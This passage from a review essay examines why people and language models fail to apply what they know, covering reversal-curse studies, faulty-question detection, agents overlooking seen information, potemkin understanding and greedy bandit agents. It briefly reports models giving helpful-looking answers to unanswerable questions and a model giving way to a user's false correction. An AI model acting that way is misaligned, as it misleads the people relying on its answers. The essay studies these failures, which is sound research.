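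In the last experiment, which combined all the changes, 17 of 23 students (74%) solved the problem without a hint a week later. It made no clear difference whether they had solved the aquarium problem themselves or only read its solution. The success rate was much higher than the 7% in the second experiment, but reaching it took three examples, careful questions, and a problem whose wording repeated the key idea, as the wording of problems at work seldom does.

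Experienced professionals have the same trouble. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, taught 124 management consultants, with about 15 years of work experience on average, about contingent contracts, which are agreements whose terms depend on a future event. For example, if a buyer expects a shop's sales to fall and the seller expects them to rise, they can tie the price to future sales instead of arguing about the forecast. All the consultants read two cases involving these contracts. Half compared the cases, and half described each one separately. They then negotiated in pairs over a new case in which a contingent contract was the best solution. Of the pairs who had compared the cases, 59% used one, compared with 33% of the others. Only 17% of the consultants who described the cases separately linked the two in any way, although the cases were on consecutive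 pages.

Before the negotiation, each consultant also tried to recall an example of the same principle, preferably from their own experience. Of the 64 consultants who had compared the cases, 35 gave a complete example, as did 21 of the 60 who hadn't. Many of these memories must have been years old, so the comparison can't have changed how the consultants first stored them and must have given them a better cue. Gentner and colleagues explain this by saying that a memory comes to mind when it matches what a person is thinking about now. Most details of a case, such as the people and the goods, match nothing in other cases that follow the same principle. Comparing two cases removes the details in which they differ, and the pattern that remains matches many more memories. The consultants who compared the cases also described the principle more accurately, which probably helped by giving them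 a clearer idea of what they were looking for.

### How a language model comes to store a fact

Language models pick up facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. For example, training might give a model the words "The capital of France is". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its internal numbers are then adjusted to make "Paris" more probable next time. After enough adjustments, the model completes this sentence and many related ones correctly. But it has to produce the fact from the preceding text, which serves roughly the same role as a cue does for a person. It has no entry for France that it could look up from any direction.

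A language model may be able to recall a fact in one direction but not the other. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts stated in one order, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models couldn't answer, and they gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. OpenAI's GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It was right 79% of the time when asked to name the parent of a celebrity such as Tom Cruise, but only 33% of the time when given the parent and asked for the celebrity. The models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the problem was retrieving facts from training rather than doing the logic.

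Allen-Zhu and Li studied the same problem in *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers that began in 2023, using models whose training text they controlled completely. They invented biographies for 100,000 people and trained a model on them. They then taught it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the same questions about the other half. When the training text contained one biography of each person, the model could reproduce the biographies but answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. When the text contained five biographies of each person, with varied wording and sentence order, the model answered more than 90% correctly.

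Looking inside the models suggested that a model trained on only one biography of a person tends to link the birthplace to the sentences before it. With several biographies, the model links the birthplace to the person's name, because only the name reliably comes before it. This is a little like what happened to the students who compared two stories, since variety removes the accidental details in both cases.

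A model that can state a fact may still be unable to do anything else with it. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could give someone's date of birth, but they did little better than guessing at whether the month was even or odd unless they wrote the date down first. Writing it down helps because the date is then in the preceding text, and the model can use it like a fact in the prompt. Written reasoning didn't help with reverse questions, such as who was born on a given date in a given city, because the model needs the person's name to write down the date, and the name is the missing answer.

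Combining two facts caused similar trouble. To say when the author of a novel was born, a model has to retrieve the author's name and then use it to retrieve the year. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap*, Press and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-3 models got such combined questions wrong about 40% of the time even when they had answered both simple questions correctly. This application gap didn't shrink as the models grew, but it narrowed when they wrote out the intermediate questions. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni and colleagues taught models pairs of invented facts that never appeared in the same document. The models often combined the facts successfully when they reasoned in writing, but failed completely otherwise.

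### What written reasoning and further training repair

Those models are old, and most current ones write out some reasoning before they answer, which prevents many failures of the birth-month kind. But the underlying weakness persisted after the models of 2023. In a controlled study, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that models often still failed to reverse facts they had learned in further training, or to draw simple conclusions from them. The models did better when the same facts were in the prompt. The researchers prevented some of the failures by having a model draw such conclusions from the prompt and then adding them to the training text. However, the small model in *Composition Collapse* had all the facts in its prompt and still usually failed to combine them.

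Reinforcement learning, which has a model try answers and adjusts it towards those that earn a reward, can also make stored facts easier to retrieve. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models for answering factual questions correctly, with no written reasoning allowed. They removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the models couldn't improve by learning the answers. The models still gave about 27% more correct answers on average than before the training. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 21% to 34%. Telling the original models to reason step by step gave smaller and less consistent gains.

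The models could mostly produce the new answers before the training. Yang and colleagues first had each untrained model answer every question 128 times. Among questions that a model normally got wrong, the training fixed about 84% of those where the right answer had appeared in at least half of the tries, and about 52% of those where it had appeared in 9 to 16. Where it had never appeared, the training fixed only 6–13%. Given 256 tries, the untrained models usually produced the answers that the trained models gave on their first. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, especially on questions with few plausible answers, but guessing wouldn't explain why the trained models did so much better on facts they had never practised.

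On SimpleQA, a set of much harder questions, the models answered 4–5% correctly before and after the training, which suggests they had little stored knowledge to unlock. All of these questions ask for a fact directly. The training made recall on request more reliable, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether a model would also recall the fact during a task that never mentions it.

The rest of a conversation can interfere with recall too. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) took facts that a small Llama model had stated correctly in reply to two differently worded questions, and pressed the model until it accepted a false correction. They then asked again, telling it to use its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. The model answered 16 of 46 questions correctly with the whole conversation in its context, and 42 with a neutral history instead, so the facts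 had not been erased. The model may have failed to retrieve them, or it may still have been going along with the user. The Qwen and DeepSeek models tested in the same way showed no clear effect.

### Flaws that models find only when asked

A model can also have everything it needs to spot a mistake but not look for one. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) collected more than 15,000 science questions that have no valid answer because they contradict themselves, assume something false or leave out something essential. Students wrote most of them by including natural mistakes. The test set has 1,000 questions that two annotators independently judged faulty.

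In one of their examples, a program sorts cases into positive and negative, with equal numbers of each. According to the question, the program is right 95% of the time, 90% of the cases it labels positive really are, and it finds 85% of the positive cases. Asked for the F1 score, a standard combination of the last two figures, GPT-4 put them into the formula and got 0.874. But the three figures can't all be true. Out of 100 positive and 100 negative cases, the program would miss 15 positives and wrongly label about 9 negatives as positive, so it would be right about 88% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether anything was wrong with the question, it said that the figures were inconsistent.

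Ahn and colleagues put the test questions to four models in three ways. They asked the question alone, asked it with an instruction to explain any issue that prevented a valid answer, or asked directly whether the question had such an issue. The table shows how often each model identified the flaw.

| Model | Question alone | With the added sentence | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
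| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The paper doesn't give the application gap, but its totals put a lower limit on it. Even if Qwen also identified, when asked, every flaw it had pointed out unasked, it still passed over at least 88% of the flaws it could identify (1 − 10.8/95.0). For GPT-4 the figure is at least 60%.

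These figures may be too high for two reasons. First, every question in the test is faulty, so a model that always answered "yes, there is an issue" would score 100% when asked directly, and the researchers didn't measure how often the models would say this about sound questions. Second, the test is strict about what counts as noticing a flaw. One question mentions −2 moles of magnesium and then asks for the name of C6H12O6. A model that ignores the magnesium and answers "glucose" fails, although many people would be happy with that answer. Still, it would take a lot of false alarms to explain a difference of 50 to 80 points, and some flaws do make an answer useless, as when a question asks for the F1 score of a program that cannot exist.

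The researchers read 646 pairs of GPT-4 responses in which the model had found the flaw when asked but missed it otherwise. In about 35%, it calculated without checking whether the situation was possible. In about 25%, it answered only a part of the question that made sense, and in about 12% it seemed to prefer a helpful-looking answer to saying that there wasn't one. All three errors make sense for a system that has learned mostly from questions with answers. A question that looks like a routine exercise cues the model to solve it much more strongly than to doubt it.

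To change this, Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen to start each response with a marker that commits it either to answering the question or to examining it for flaws. The training examples were Qwen's own responses when asked to answer faulty questions and when asked to check them. With no warning in the prompt, the trained model identified 67.8% of the flaws, up from 10.8%, while its scores on two tests of ordinary reasoning barely changed. Its training included no judgements from a stronger model, so most of the improvement probably came from using an ability it already had. A model that checks more often may also find flaws in valid questions. A version trained on GPT-4's responses did this for about 13% of the valid questions in one of the two reasoning tests, but for none in the other.

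All four models are well behind the best models of 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. However, the separate check for data leakage in *MLE-STAR* relies on the same difference.

### Information that an agent has already seen

An agent can use what it reads during a task as well as what it learned in training, because whatever it reads becomes part of the text it works from. This should make retrieval easier, but an agent can still fail to look. Some agents don't open papers that researchers have supplied for the task. Others find the information they need and then proceed without using it.

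Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, give the example of a shopping assistant asked to order the items on a checklist. The cart already contains three other things from earlier browsing, but a careless agent places the order without checking the cart. To see how common such mistakes are, the researchers examined 30 failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks. In AppWorld, agents carry out errands across nine simulated apps, such as email and online shopping. In ALFWorld, they do household tasks in a world described in text.

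In 20 of the 30 ALFWorld failures and 10 of the 30 AppWorld failures, the agent had already received the information it needed and then did something that contradicted it. In another 8 ALFWorld failures and 11 AppWorld failures, the agent never obtained the information. One agent, asked to delete a payment card from all the user's apps, deleted it from one and assumed that no other app had it. The exact shares are uncertain because the samples are small and the researchers classified the AppWorld failures with a language model and the ALFWorld ones with a simple script. The samples also include only failed runs, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents overlook something and succeed anyway.

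Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents overlook information they have seen either because it came up many steps earlier or because it is buried in a long response full of irrelevant details. They interrupt the agent whenever it is about to change something, such as placing an order or deleting an email. A second agent then receives the proposed action, the task and everything that has happened so far. It picks out earlier information relevant to the action and looks up anything missing. If the action conflicts with what it finds, it blocks the action and shows the first agent the evidence. They also instruct the first agent to explore before acting and to inspect things instead of guessing.

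On AppWorld's harder tasks, this raised the success rate of GPT-5-mini from 42.0% to 62.6% and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, from 73.4% to 84.2%. The second agent also looks things up, so the gain can't all be attributed to overlooked information. Adding that agent also makes each task more expensive.

Much of the improvement came from the instructions. On the harder tasks, GPT-5-mini reached 60.4% with the instructions alone, so the second agent added only about two points, compared with six on the easier tasks. Timing also mattered. On the easier tasks, telling the agent only to explore at the start lowered its success rate slightly, from 63.7% to 61.9%, while telling it only to inspect things before acting raised the rate to 69.6%. An agent that explores at the start doesn't yet know which details it will need, and by the time it does, it may have seen them many steps earlier.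 An agent about to place an order has a much more specific question to answer, such as what is in the cart.

Having the agent reconsider each action isn't enough either. When GPT-5-mini criticised and revised its own proposed actions without looking anything up, its success rate on the easier tasks fell to 60.1%. Jiang and colleagues found that it often rejected actions because it wrongly assumed things about the apps that it could have checked.

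## Explaining a concept and using it on cases

Someone can retrieve a rule and recite it but still be unable to apply it to a case. In *Guessing the Teacher's Password*, the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) remembers being proud at nine of knowing that light, sound and matter were all waves. Years later, after thinking about the wave equation on and off for three days, he realised he had never had any idea what physicists meant by "wave".

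In the essay's main example, a teacher asks the class why a metal plate beside a radiator feels cooler on the side near the radiator than on the far side. A student suggests heat conduction, because the teacher has used that phrase during the term. But conduction should make the near side warmer, so a student who could use the idea would notice that it doesn't explain the plate. For Yudkowsky, "heat conduction" is only a password in this case, a phrase that earns approval without changing what the student expects to observe. Someone who understood conduction could predict what a thermometer would read at the next point on the plate.

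Yudkowsky had no data, but physics teachers have measured something similar. In *Peer Instruction* (1997), Eric Mazur describes putting two circuit problems on a Harvard exam. One was a standard textbook problem in which students calculated a current and a voltage. The other needed no calculation. Students saw a circuit with three identical light bulbs and a switch that let the current bypass one of them, and had to say what would happen to the brightness of each bulb when the switch closed. Anyone who understands circuits should find the bulb problem easier, but 39% of the students did much worse on it than on the calculation, and only 9% did much worse on the calculation.

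Physics teachers have used the Force Concept Inventory since 1992 to test for the same weakness with everyday-language questions about forces. One question is about a heavy truck that hits a small car. Many students who can recite Newton's third law, by which the two forces must be equal, still answer that the truck pushes harder.

### Keystone questions

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, trust exams more, at least for people. They argue that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and that a good exam rules these out. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a teacher can detect it with very few questions.

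In their formal version, X is the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that labels each piece of text 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is a smallest set of items for which the following is true:

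if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

So a person who gets every item in S right must have understood the concept.

Suppose people who misunderstand haikus always make one of two mistakes. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and others count any three-line poem as a haiku. Both groups will call a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables a haiku. Anyone who rejects it must have understood the concept, so this one poem is a keystone set. But a language model might reject the poem because it contains a comma. It would then pass the test with an interpretation that no person holds, and go on to reject every real haiku with a comma.

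Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, fake settlements built for show. A potemkin is an item that a model gets wrong despite getting the keystone questions right. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people don't, an exam written for people may not detect those misunderstandings.

### Testing definitions against use

To look for potemkins, the researchers used definitions as keystones, assuming that a person who can clearly define a concept understands it. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku; 9 concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, and the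 researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

The models then used the concepts in three tasks. In classification, they decided whether something was an example of the concept. In generation, they wrote an example that met extra conditions, such as including the word "gravity". In editing, they changed something so that it became an example or stopped being one.

One editing question asked GPT-4o to fill in a missing word in a four-line poem with the rhyme scheme ABAB. GPT-4o had correctly explained that in this scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The first, second and fourth lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", and the missing word ended the third line, which described how a cat was "sitting". The model needed a rhyme for "out", such as "about", but chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly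 said no. So GPT-4o could state the rule and recognise that its word broke it, but used neither piece of knowledge when choosing the word. Perhaps it chose "soft" because the word suits a cat and sounds a little like "frost" and "lost".

GPT-4o made a similar mistake with triangles. It explained that any two sides must add up to more than the third, but when asked for a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it answered 4.

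The potemkin rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong about concepts it defined correctly. It is an application gap, but the researchers doubled it for classification, where guessing would be right half the time. A classification rate of 1 therefore means the model did no better than guessing.

| Task | Published potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 28% |
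| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

A critical review, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that the doubling makes the failures look larger than they are, and halves all three rates to undo it. But the rates for generation and editing were never doubled. For example, GPT-4o's published failure rate for generating examples of biases is 0.18, or 2 in 11, and there were 11 biases with one example each. The review is right that a reader who takes 0.55 to mean that models got 55% of the classifications wrong will be badly misled. But doubling makes sense as a correction for guessing, since a model that answers at random shouldn't get credit for half its answers.

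### What the failures can and cannot show

Failure rates varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. When the models had to generate examples in game theory, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time and GPT-4o failed 78% of the time. When they had to generate examples of psychological biases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never failed and no model failed more than 27% of the time.

Some of the game theory failures may have had little to do with the concepts. The models had to build payoff tables that also met other conditions, such as having an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, from which no player can gain without another losing. A model could understand the concept and still get the arithmetic wrong. The researchers also sometimes asked for a symmetric game in which no number appears twice, which looks impossible because each player's payoffs in a symmetric game must also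 appear among the other's. This affects at most 7 of the 63 generated games, so it can't explain the overall result.

Classification has a different weakness, because some of the errors on the biases may be reasonable disagreements. The models read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the one that at least two of three psychologists had chosen. It's often debatable whether a worried post is an example of catastrophising. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 41% of the posts, compared with about 9% of the game theory examples.

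The more important objection is that people also define concepts and then misapply them. The review points out that students memorise definitions to pass exams, and the Harvard students show that even solving a standard problem doesn't guarantee understanding. If so, a definition isn't a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues did try a stricter test, which a model passed only if it also classified up to four examples correctly. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further examples than those that had only needed to give a correct definition. This suggests that definitions weren't the only problem, but it isn't evidence about people.

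The researchers didn't give the same tasks to people who could define the concepts, so they had no human baseline. Instead, they published examples of mistakes that they thought people who understood the concept wouldn't make. Some of these are convincing, such as filling in a haiku's first line as "Old man", which has two syllables when it needs five. But hand-picked examples don't show how many of the other failures people would share. The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and models on questions about everyday situations and found that they were often inconsistent in similar ways, for example when one word in a question changed. Those questions didn't test definitions, but the result is a reason to doubt that inconsistent answers must be inhuman.

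The researchers also wanted to know whether the models had one consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or several conflicting ones. They had nine models write examples and non-examples of the 32 concepts, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether what it had written was an example. A model would contradict itself if, for instance, it offered "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) and then denied that they were one. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, a figure the researchers doubled to 0.22. GPT-4o did so about 32% of the time, but OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time.

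A model that contradicts itself has made a mistake somewhere, but a model can also be consistently wrong. This may partly explain why models that reason in writing did well on this measure without doing better overall. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only 2% of cases, but its potemkin rate for editing was 0.52, compared with 0.36 for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without such reasoning.

Mancoridis and colleagues also ran an automatic test. When a model correctly answered a question from a standard knowledge benchmark, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. To catch models that approve of everything, the researchers also had each model write slightly wrong answers and grade those. In about 31% of cases, the grade didn't match the kind of answer, right or wrong, that the model had been asked to write. The researchers double this rate to 0.62 and call the result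 a lower bound on potemkins, because the test misses cases where a model asked for a right answer gives a wrong one and grades it as right.

When a model disagrees with its own answer, it's hard to tell what the disagreement means. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a question about two people at a family reunion whose parents' grandfathers were brothers, and answered that they are third cousins. It then graded that answer as wrong, though it was right, so the model had applied the concept correctly once and incorrectly once. Other disagreements could come from an unclear question or a calculation error. The models also wrote their own questions, so a stronger model may have been tested on harder ones.

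### Newer evidence on applying concepts

The models in these tests all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the potemkin benchmark on 2026 models. The rates are therefore weak evidence about current models, but other recent experiments have tested whether the problem remains.

Kim and colleagues put the knowledge that each question required into the prompt, so that no model could lack it or fail to retrieve it. On questions that ask whether a case meets a rule's condition, seven of the eight models scored between 83.3% and 100%. On the hardest questions, where two or more rules compete, scores ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Adding a statement of how the knowledge applied raised all eight of these scores, by 2.9 to 15.3 points. These questions are harder than ordinary ones, but the results show that having the relevant facts in the prompt isn't always enough for a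 model to apply them.

Failures to apply knowledge also made up a larger share of errors as the questions got harder. On matched sets of questions, they accounted for 37.3% of three Korean models' errors when the question spelled out how the fact applied and 76.9% when rules competed. The share due to failures of knowledge fell from 41.8% to 14.3%.

Some of these gaps depend heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examined how models reason about what other people know and believe. Suppose a shopper picks up a carton of milk that has gone sour, but the carton looks normal. A model might be asked separately whether the shopper knows the milk is sour and whether the shopper will pay for it. On the SimpleToM test, a Llama model recognised people's states of mind 99.4% of the time, but was right only 27.5% of the time when it had to use them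 to predict or judge behaviour. The smallest gap for any model on that test was 21 percentage points.

On a second test, OpenToM, the differences ranged from 8.5 points down to slightly below zero. On a third, DynToM, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better on questions about how states of mind change than on questions about what they are. A model that gets 99.4% on one kind of question and 27.5% on another has a real problem with the second kind, but the differences vary too much between tests to support a single rate at which models fail to apply what they know.

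### Producing work without understanding it

In the rhyme example, GPT-4o could judge a rhyme that it had failed to produce. Two years earlier, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) had argued that models tend to have the opposite problem. People usually need to understand something before they can produce expert work on it, but models learn directly from expert work, so the paper proposed that they could learn to produce work they don't understand. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, and then said that the story mentioned only one design.

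The hypothesis is that a model will be worse at judging than a person who produces equally good work, though not necessarily worse at judging than at producing. To test this, the researchers gave people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tasks from 13 collections of language problems, such as continuing a conversation or summarising an article. Some tasks required writing an answer and others required choosing the right one from a list. In 10 of the 13 collections, at least one model beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. Both models did so in 7.

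In a test on summaries, GPT-4 chose correctly 100% of the time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when their errors were hard to spot. People's accuracy stayed high on both versions.

The other half of the evidence is weaker. West and colleagues asked models about text the models had written, but they assumed, without measuring it, that people would almost always answer questions about their own writing correctly. They also assumed that models were better than ordinary people at making images. Their image tests used one system to make the pictures and others to interpret them, so the tests couldn't show that any system had made something it didn't understand. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya quotes one of the researchers, Nouha Dziri, as saying that for people "understanding is a prerequisite" for writing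 correct text. Students who repeat a teacher's phrases are a counterexample, at least for short answers.

Since then, researchers have mostly found and used the opposite pattern, in which models check answers better than they produce them. For example, a program can have a model write many solutions and then use a checker to pick the best. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also found that models were better at checking facts than at producing them, but only at a certain stage of training on those facts. Its experiments used invented facts, and it notes that West and colleagues tested very different tasks, so both findings could be right. Which ability is stronger seems to depend on the task and on how much a model has learned about it.

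It can also be hard to tell when the two abilities disagree. A model asked to name a fruit might be much more likely to say "apple" than "quince", although it would accept both when checking them. This is a preference between right answers, not a misunderstanding. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) corrects for such preferences by subtracting a score for how likely the model is to give the same answer when asked for a wrong one. Training with this correction raised the correlation between what models tended to produce and what they approved of by up to 27 percentage points more than the best earlier method, usually without making them worse at checking. So at least some of the disagreement comes from how developers have trained the models, and more training can reduce it.

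### Separate paths for stating and executing a rule

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, gives a more pessimistic explanation. Asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11, but it could explain how to compare decimals by lining up the points and comparing the digits from left to right. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and argues that language models learn to describe procedures and to carry them out along separate paths, and that nothing in their training connects the two.

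The argument has three parts. The first is that a model learns its initial representation of a piece of text from every context in which that text appears. When Zhang had a small Llama model complete the phrase "9.11 is a", it suggested words such as "day" and "tragedy", presumably because of the attacks of 11 September. For "9.9 is a", it suggested "number" and "decimal". The second is that the parts of the network that would have to do arithmetic can't multiply exactly, so training fills them with remembered patterns. The third is that, for a model learning to predict text, explaining multiplication and answering 23 × 17 are unrelated prediction tasks, so being good at the first needn't help with the second.

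To look for the separate paths, Zhang gave the Llama model 250 arithmetic problems in three forms. One explained the method, one stated the calculation in symbols (56 × 76 = 4256), and one described the same calculation with a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. The model's internal representations of the explanations formed a separate group, while those of the two kinds of calculation were closer to each other.

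Zhang's theory predicts this result, but the result could have a simpler cause. Both kinds of calculation include the answer, 4256, and the explanation doesn't, so the model may only be representing different texts differently. The experiment also examined how the model represents finished calculations it reads, so it doesn't show how the model would do a calculation itself.

Other studies fit parts of the theory. Ananya describes an experiment in which Dziri's team trained GPT-3, a much older model, on almost all multiplication problems up to four digits by two digits, with worked steps for many of them. It was nearly perfect on problems from its training but did badly on new ones, and some of its correct answers came with completely wrong steps. *How Far Are We?* (2026) found that models in a mathematical modelling contest scored highest on identifying and formulating the problem, and lower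 on solving it, writing the code and analysing the results. But later stages build on earlier ones, so small early mistakes could cause some of that decline.

The claim that models can't do exact arithmetic is weaker. To give the right product, a network only needs to make the correct digits the most probable ones, and a good approximation can do that for numbers up to a given length. Zhang also wrongly places multiplication outside TC⁰, a class that includes every problem a model can solve without writing out intermediate steps. Complexity theorists have known since the 1980s that multiplying whole numbers is in that class. Learning to multiply reliably may still be hard for a model, but these arguments don't show that it is impossible.

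Zhang accepts that writing out intermediate steps lets a model solve many more problems, and limits the theory to models that work without such steps or outside tools. Zhang thinks written reasoning works around the problem without fixing it, and predicts that the separate paths will also turn up in models trained to reason. Whether the problem is fixed or worked around may not matter much to someone who only needs the right answer.

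Zhang's opening example is also hard for the theory to explain. When Claude Sonnet 4 explained how to compare decimals, it used 9.9 and 9.11 as its example and correctly concluded that 9.9 is larger. If explaining and calculating used separate paths, working through the explanation shouldn't have produced the right result. It seems more likely that the model could carry out the procedure but the direct question didn't prompt it to.

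## From a correct judgement to the action taken

A driver who has decided to turn left for the supermarket may turn right instead, because that is the route to work. The driver knows where the supermarket is and still wants to go there, so the mistake differs from knowingly breaking a rule because something else is more tempting. Language models make similar mistakes, working out which action is best and then taking another. To show this, researchers need to know what a model judged best at the time as well as what it did. The easiest way to find out is to have the model write down its judgement just before it acts.

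### A game with coloured buttons

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* with a multi-armed bandit, a standard decision problem named after slot machines. They told a model that it was in a room with several coloured buttons. Each press gives a random reward, which can be negative. Each button has a fixed average reward, which the model doesn't know. The model gets 50 presses, sees the rewards from its earlier presses, and has to collect as much as it can. The button with the best record is a fairly safe choice, but one the model has hardly tried might have a higher average.

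The upper-confidence-bound rule is a well-known way to balance the two. It gives every button a score, which is the button's average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks with each press. In a simple version, the bonus is √(1/n), where n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. Suppose the red button has paid 0.6 on average over nine presses, and the blue one paid 0.2 on its only press:

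red: 0.6 + √(1/9) ≈ 0.93

blue: 0.2 + √(1/1) = 1.2

The rule picks blue, because a single press is weak evidence that blue is worse. If blue gives 0.2 again, its score drops to 0.2 + √(1/2) ≈ 0.91, and the rule goes back to red. An unpressed button gets an infinite score, so the rule tries every button once before repeating any.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them. It did so at every step of 64 games. They counted a calculation as correct if the button the model scored highest really had the highest score, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. They called a press greedy if the model chose the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried, when another button had the highest score overall. The table gives each combination as a share of all decisions.

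| | Best button | Greedy choice | Other button | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% | 90.3% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Schmied and colleagues report that 87% of the model's calculations were correct, although their breakdown adds up to about 90%. After a correct calculation, the model pressed the best button only about 24% of the time and made the greedy choice about 64% of the time. Its application gap was therefore about 76%.

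Schmied and colleagues print one of the model's replies, written when it had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47, and every other button an infinite score, with a note that it would explore those later. It then wrote that green had the highest score and pressed green. It explained that, although the untried buttons had priority, green's score was "high enough to warrant another try".

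In this reply, the press matches the model's final conclusion. The mistake comes one step earlier, when the model takes 1.47 to be the highest score on a list that includes infinity. It is debatable whether the model judged correctly and then acted otherwise, or had all the right numbers and judged wrongly. The 87% figure for knowing what to do includes both kinds of case.

Once the model has tried every button, choosing the best-scoring one counts as correct, so a greedy mistake is possible only while some button remains untried. Most of the application gap comes from the model's tendency not to try new buttons, so 76% isn't a general rate at which it fails to act on its own calculations.

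The models also failed to explore fully when they played without being told to use the rule. With ten buttons, Gemma 2 27B tried only about 65% of them in 50 presses, and the smallest version, with 2 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), tried 40%. Both did most of their exploring in the first ten presses, and doubling the length of the game didn't make them try more buttons.

Trying few buttons isn't always a bad idea, though. With 20 buttons, pressing each one once takes up 40% of a 50-press game, and the larger Gemma models lost less reward over the game than the upper-confidence-bound rule did. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen et al., 2026) reports that models trained to imitate the rule learned to beat it by exploring less, and warns against judging exploration by average results alone. Gemma 2 27B clearly failed to follow the rule as instructed, but some of its greedy presses may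 not have reduced its reward.

### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each model reasoned in writing before it pressed a button, then received that button's reward. After training, both models missed out on less reward in games they hadn't trained on. The share of the ten buttons that the smaller model tried fell at first, but ended up about 12 percentage points higher. When the researchers added a reward of 1 for every new button, that share rose further, from 50% to 70%.

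The training also weakened the smallest model's cruder tendency to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even if that button gave low rewards. When a button had appeared up to ten extra times, the model copied it in 70% of cases before training and 35% after. With many more repetitions, it still copied the button far too often after training. Gemma 2 27B mostly lacked this habit without any extra training but was still greedy.

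Written reasoning made a large difference. Without it, the smallest model barely did as well after reinforcement learning as it had done untrained but with reasoning. Yet the same model came close to the upper-confidence-bound rule when the researchers trained it on 32,000 games played by that rule, whether or not the examples included the calculations. A model can therefore learn to act as the rule requires without writing the rule out, which is close to what Ryle meant by knowing-how.

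Another remedy needed no training. When Schmied and colleagues made the models press every button once at the start, Gemma 2 27B did almost as well as the rule. It could evidently choose among buttons it had information about, and its main weakness was getting that information.

None of this shows directly that reinforcement learning makes a model follow its own calculations more often. The 76% gap was measured in the 27-billion-parameter model, and the researchers trained only the two smaller ones. All three are small by current standards, as are the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models in which the researchers found similar habits. Still, models seem able to learn to make better decisions without a known rule to copy. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* describes a method that repeatedly trains a model on whichever of its own decisions lost the least reward.

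### Beliefs, values and moves in a grid

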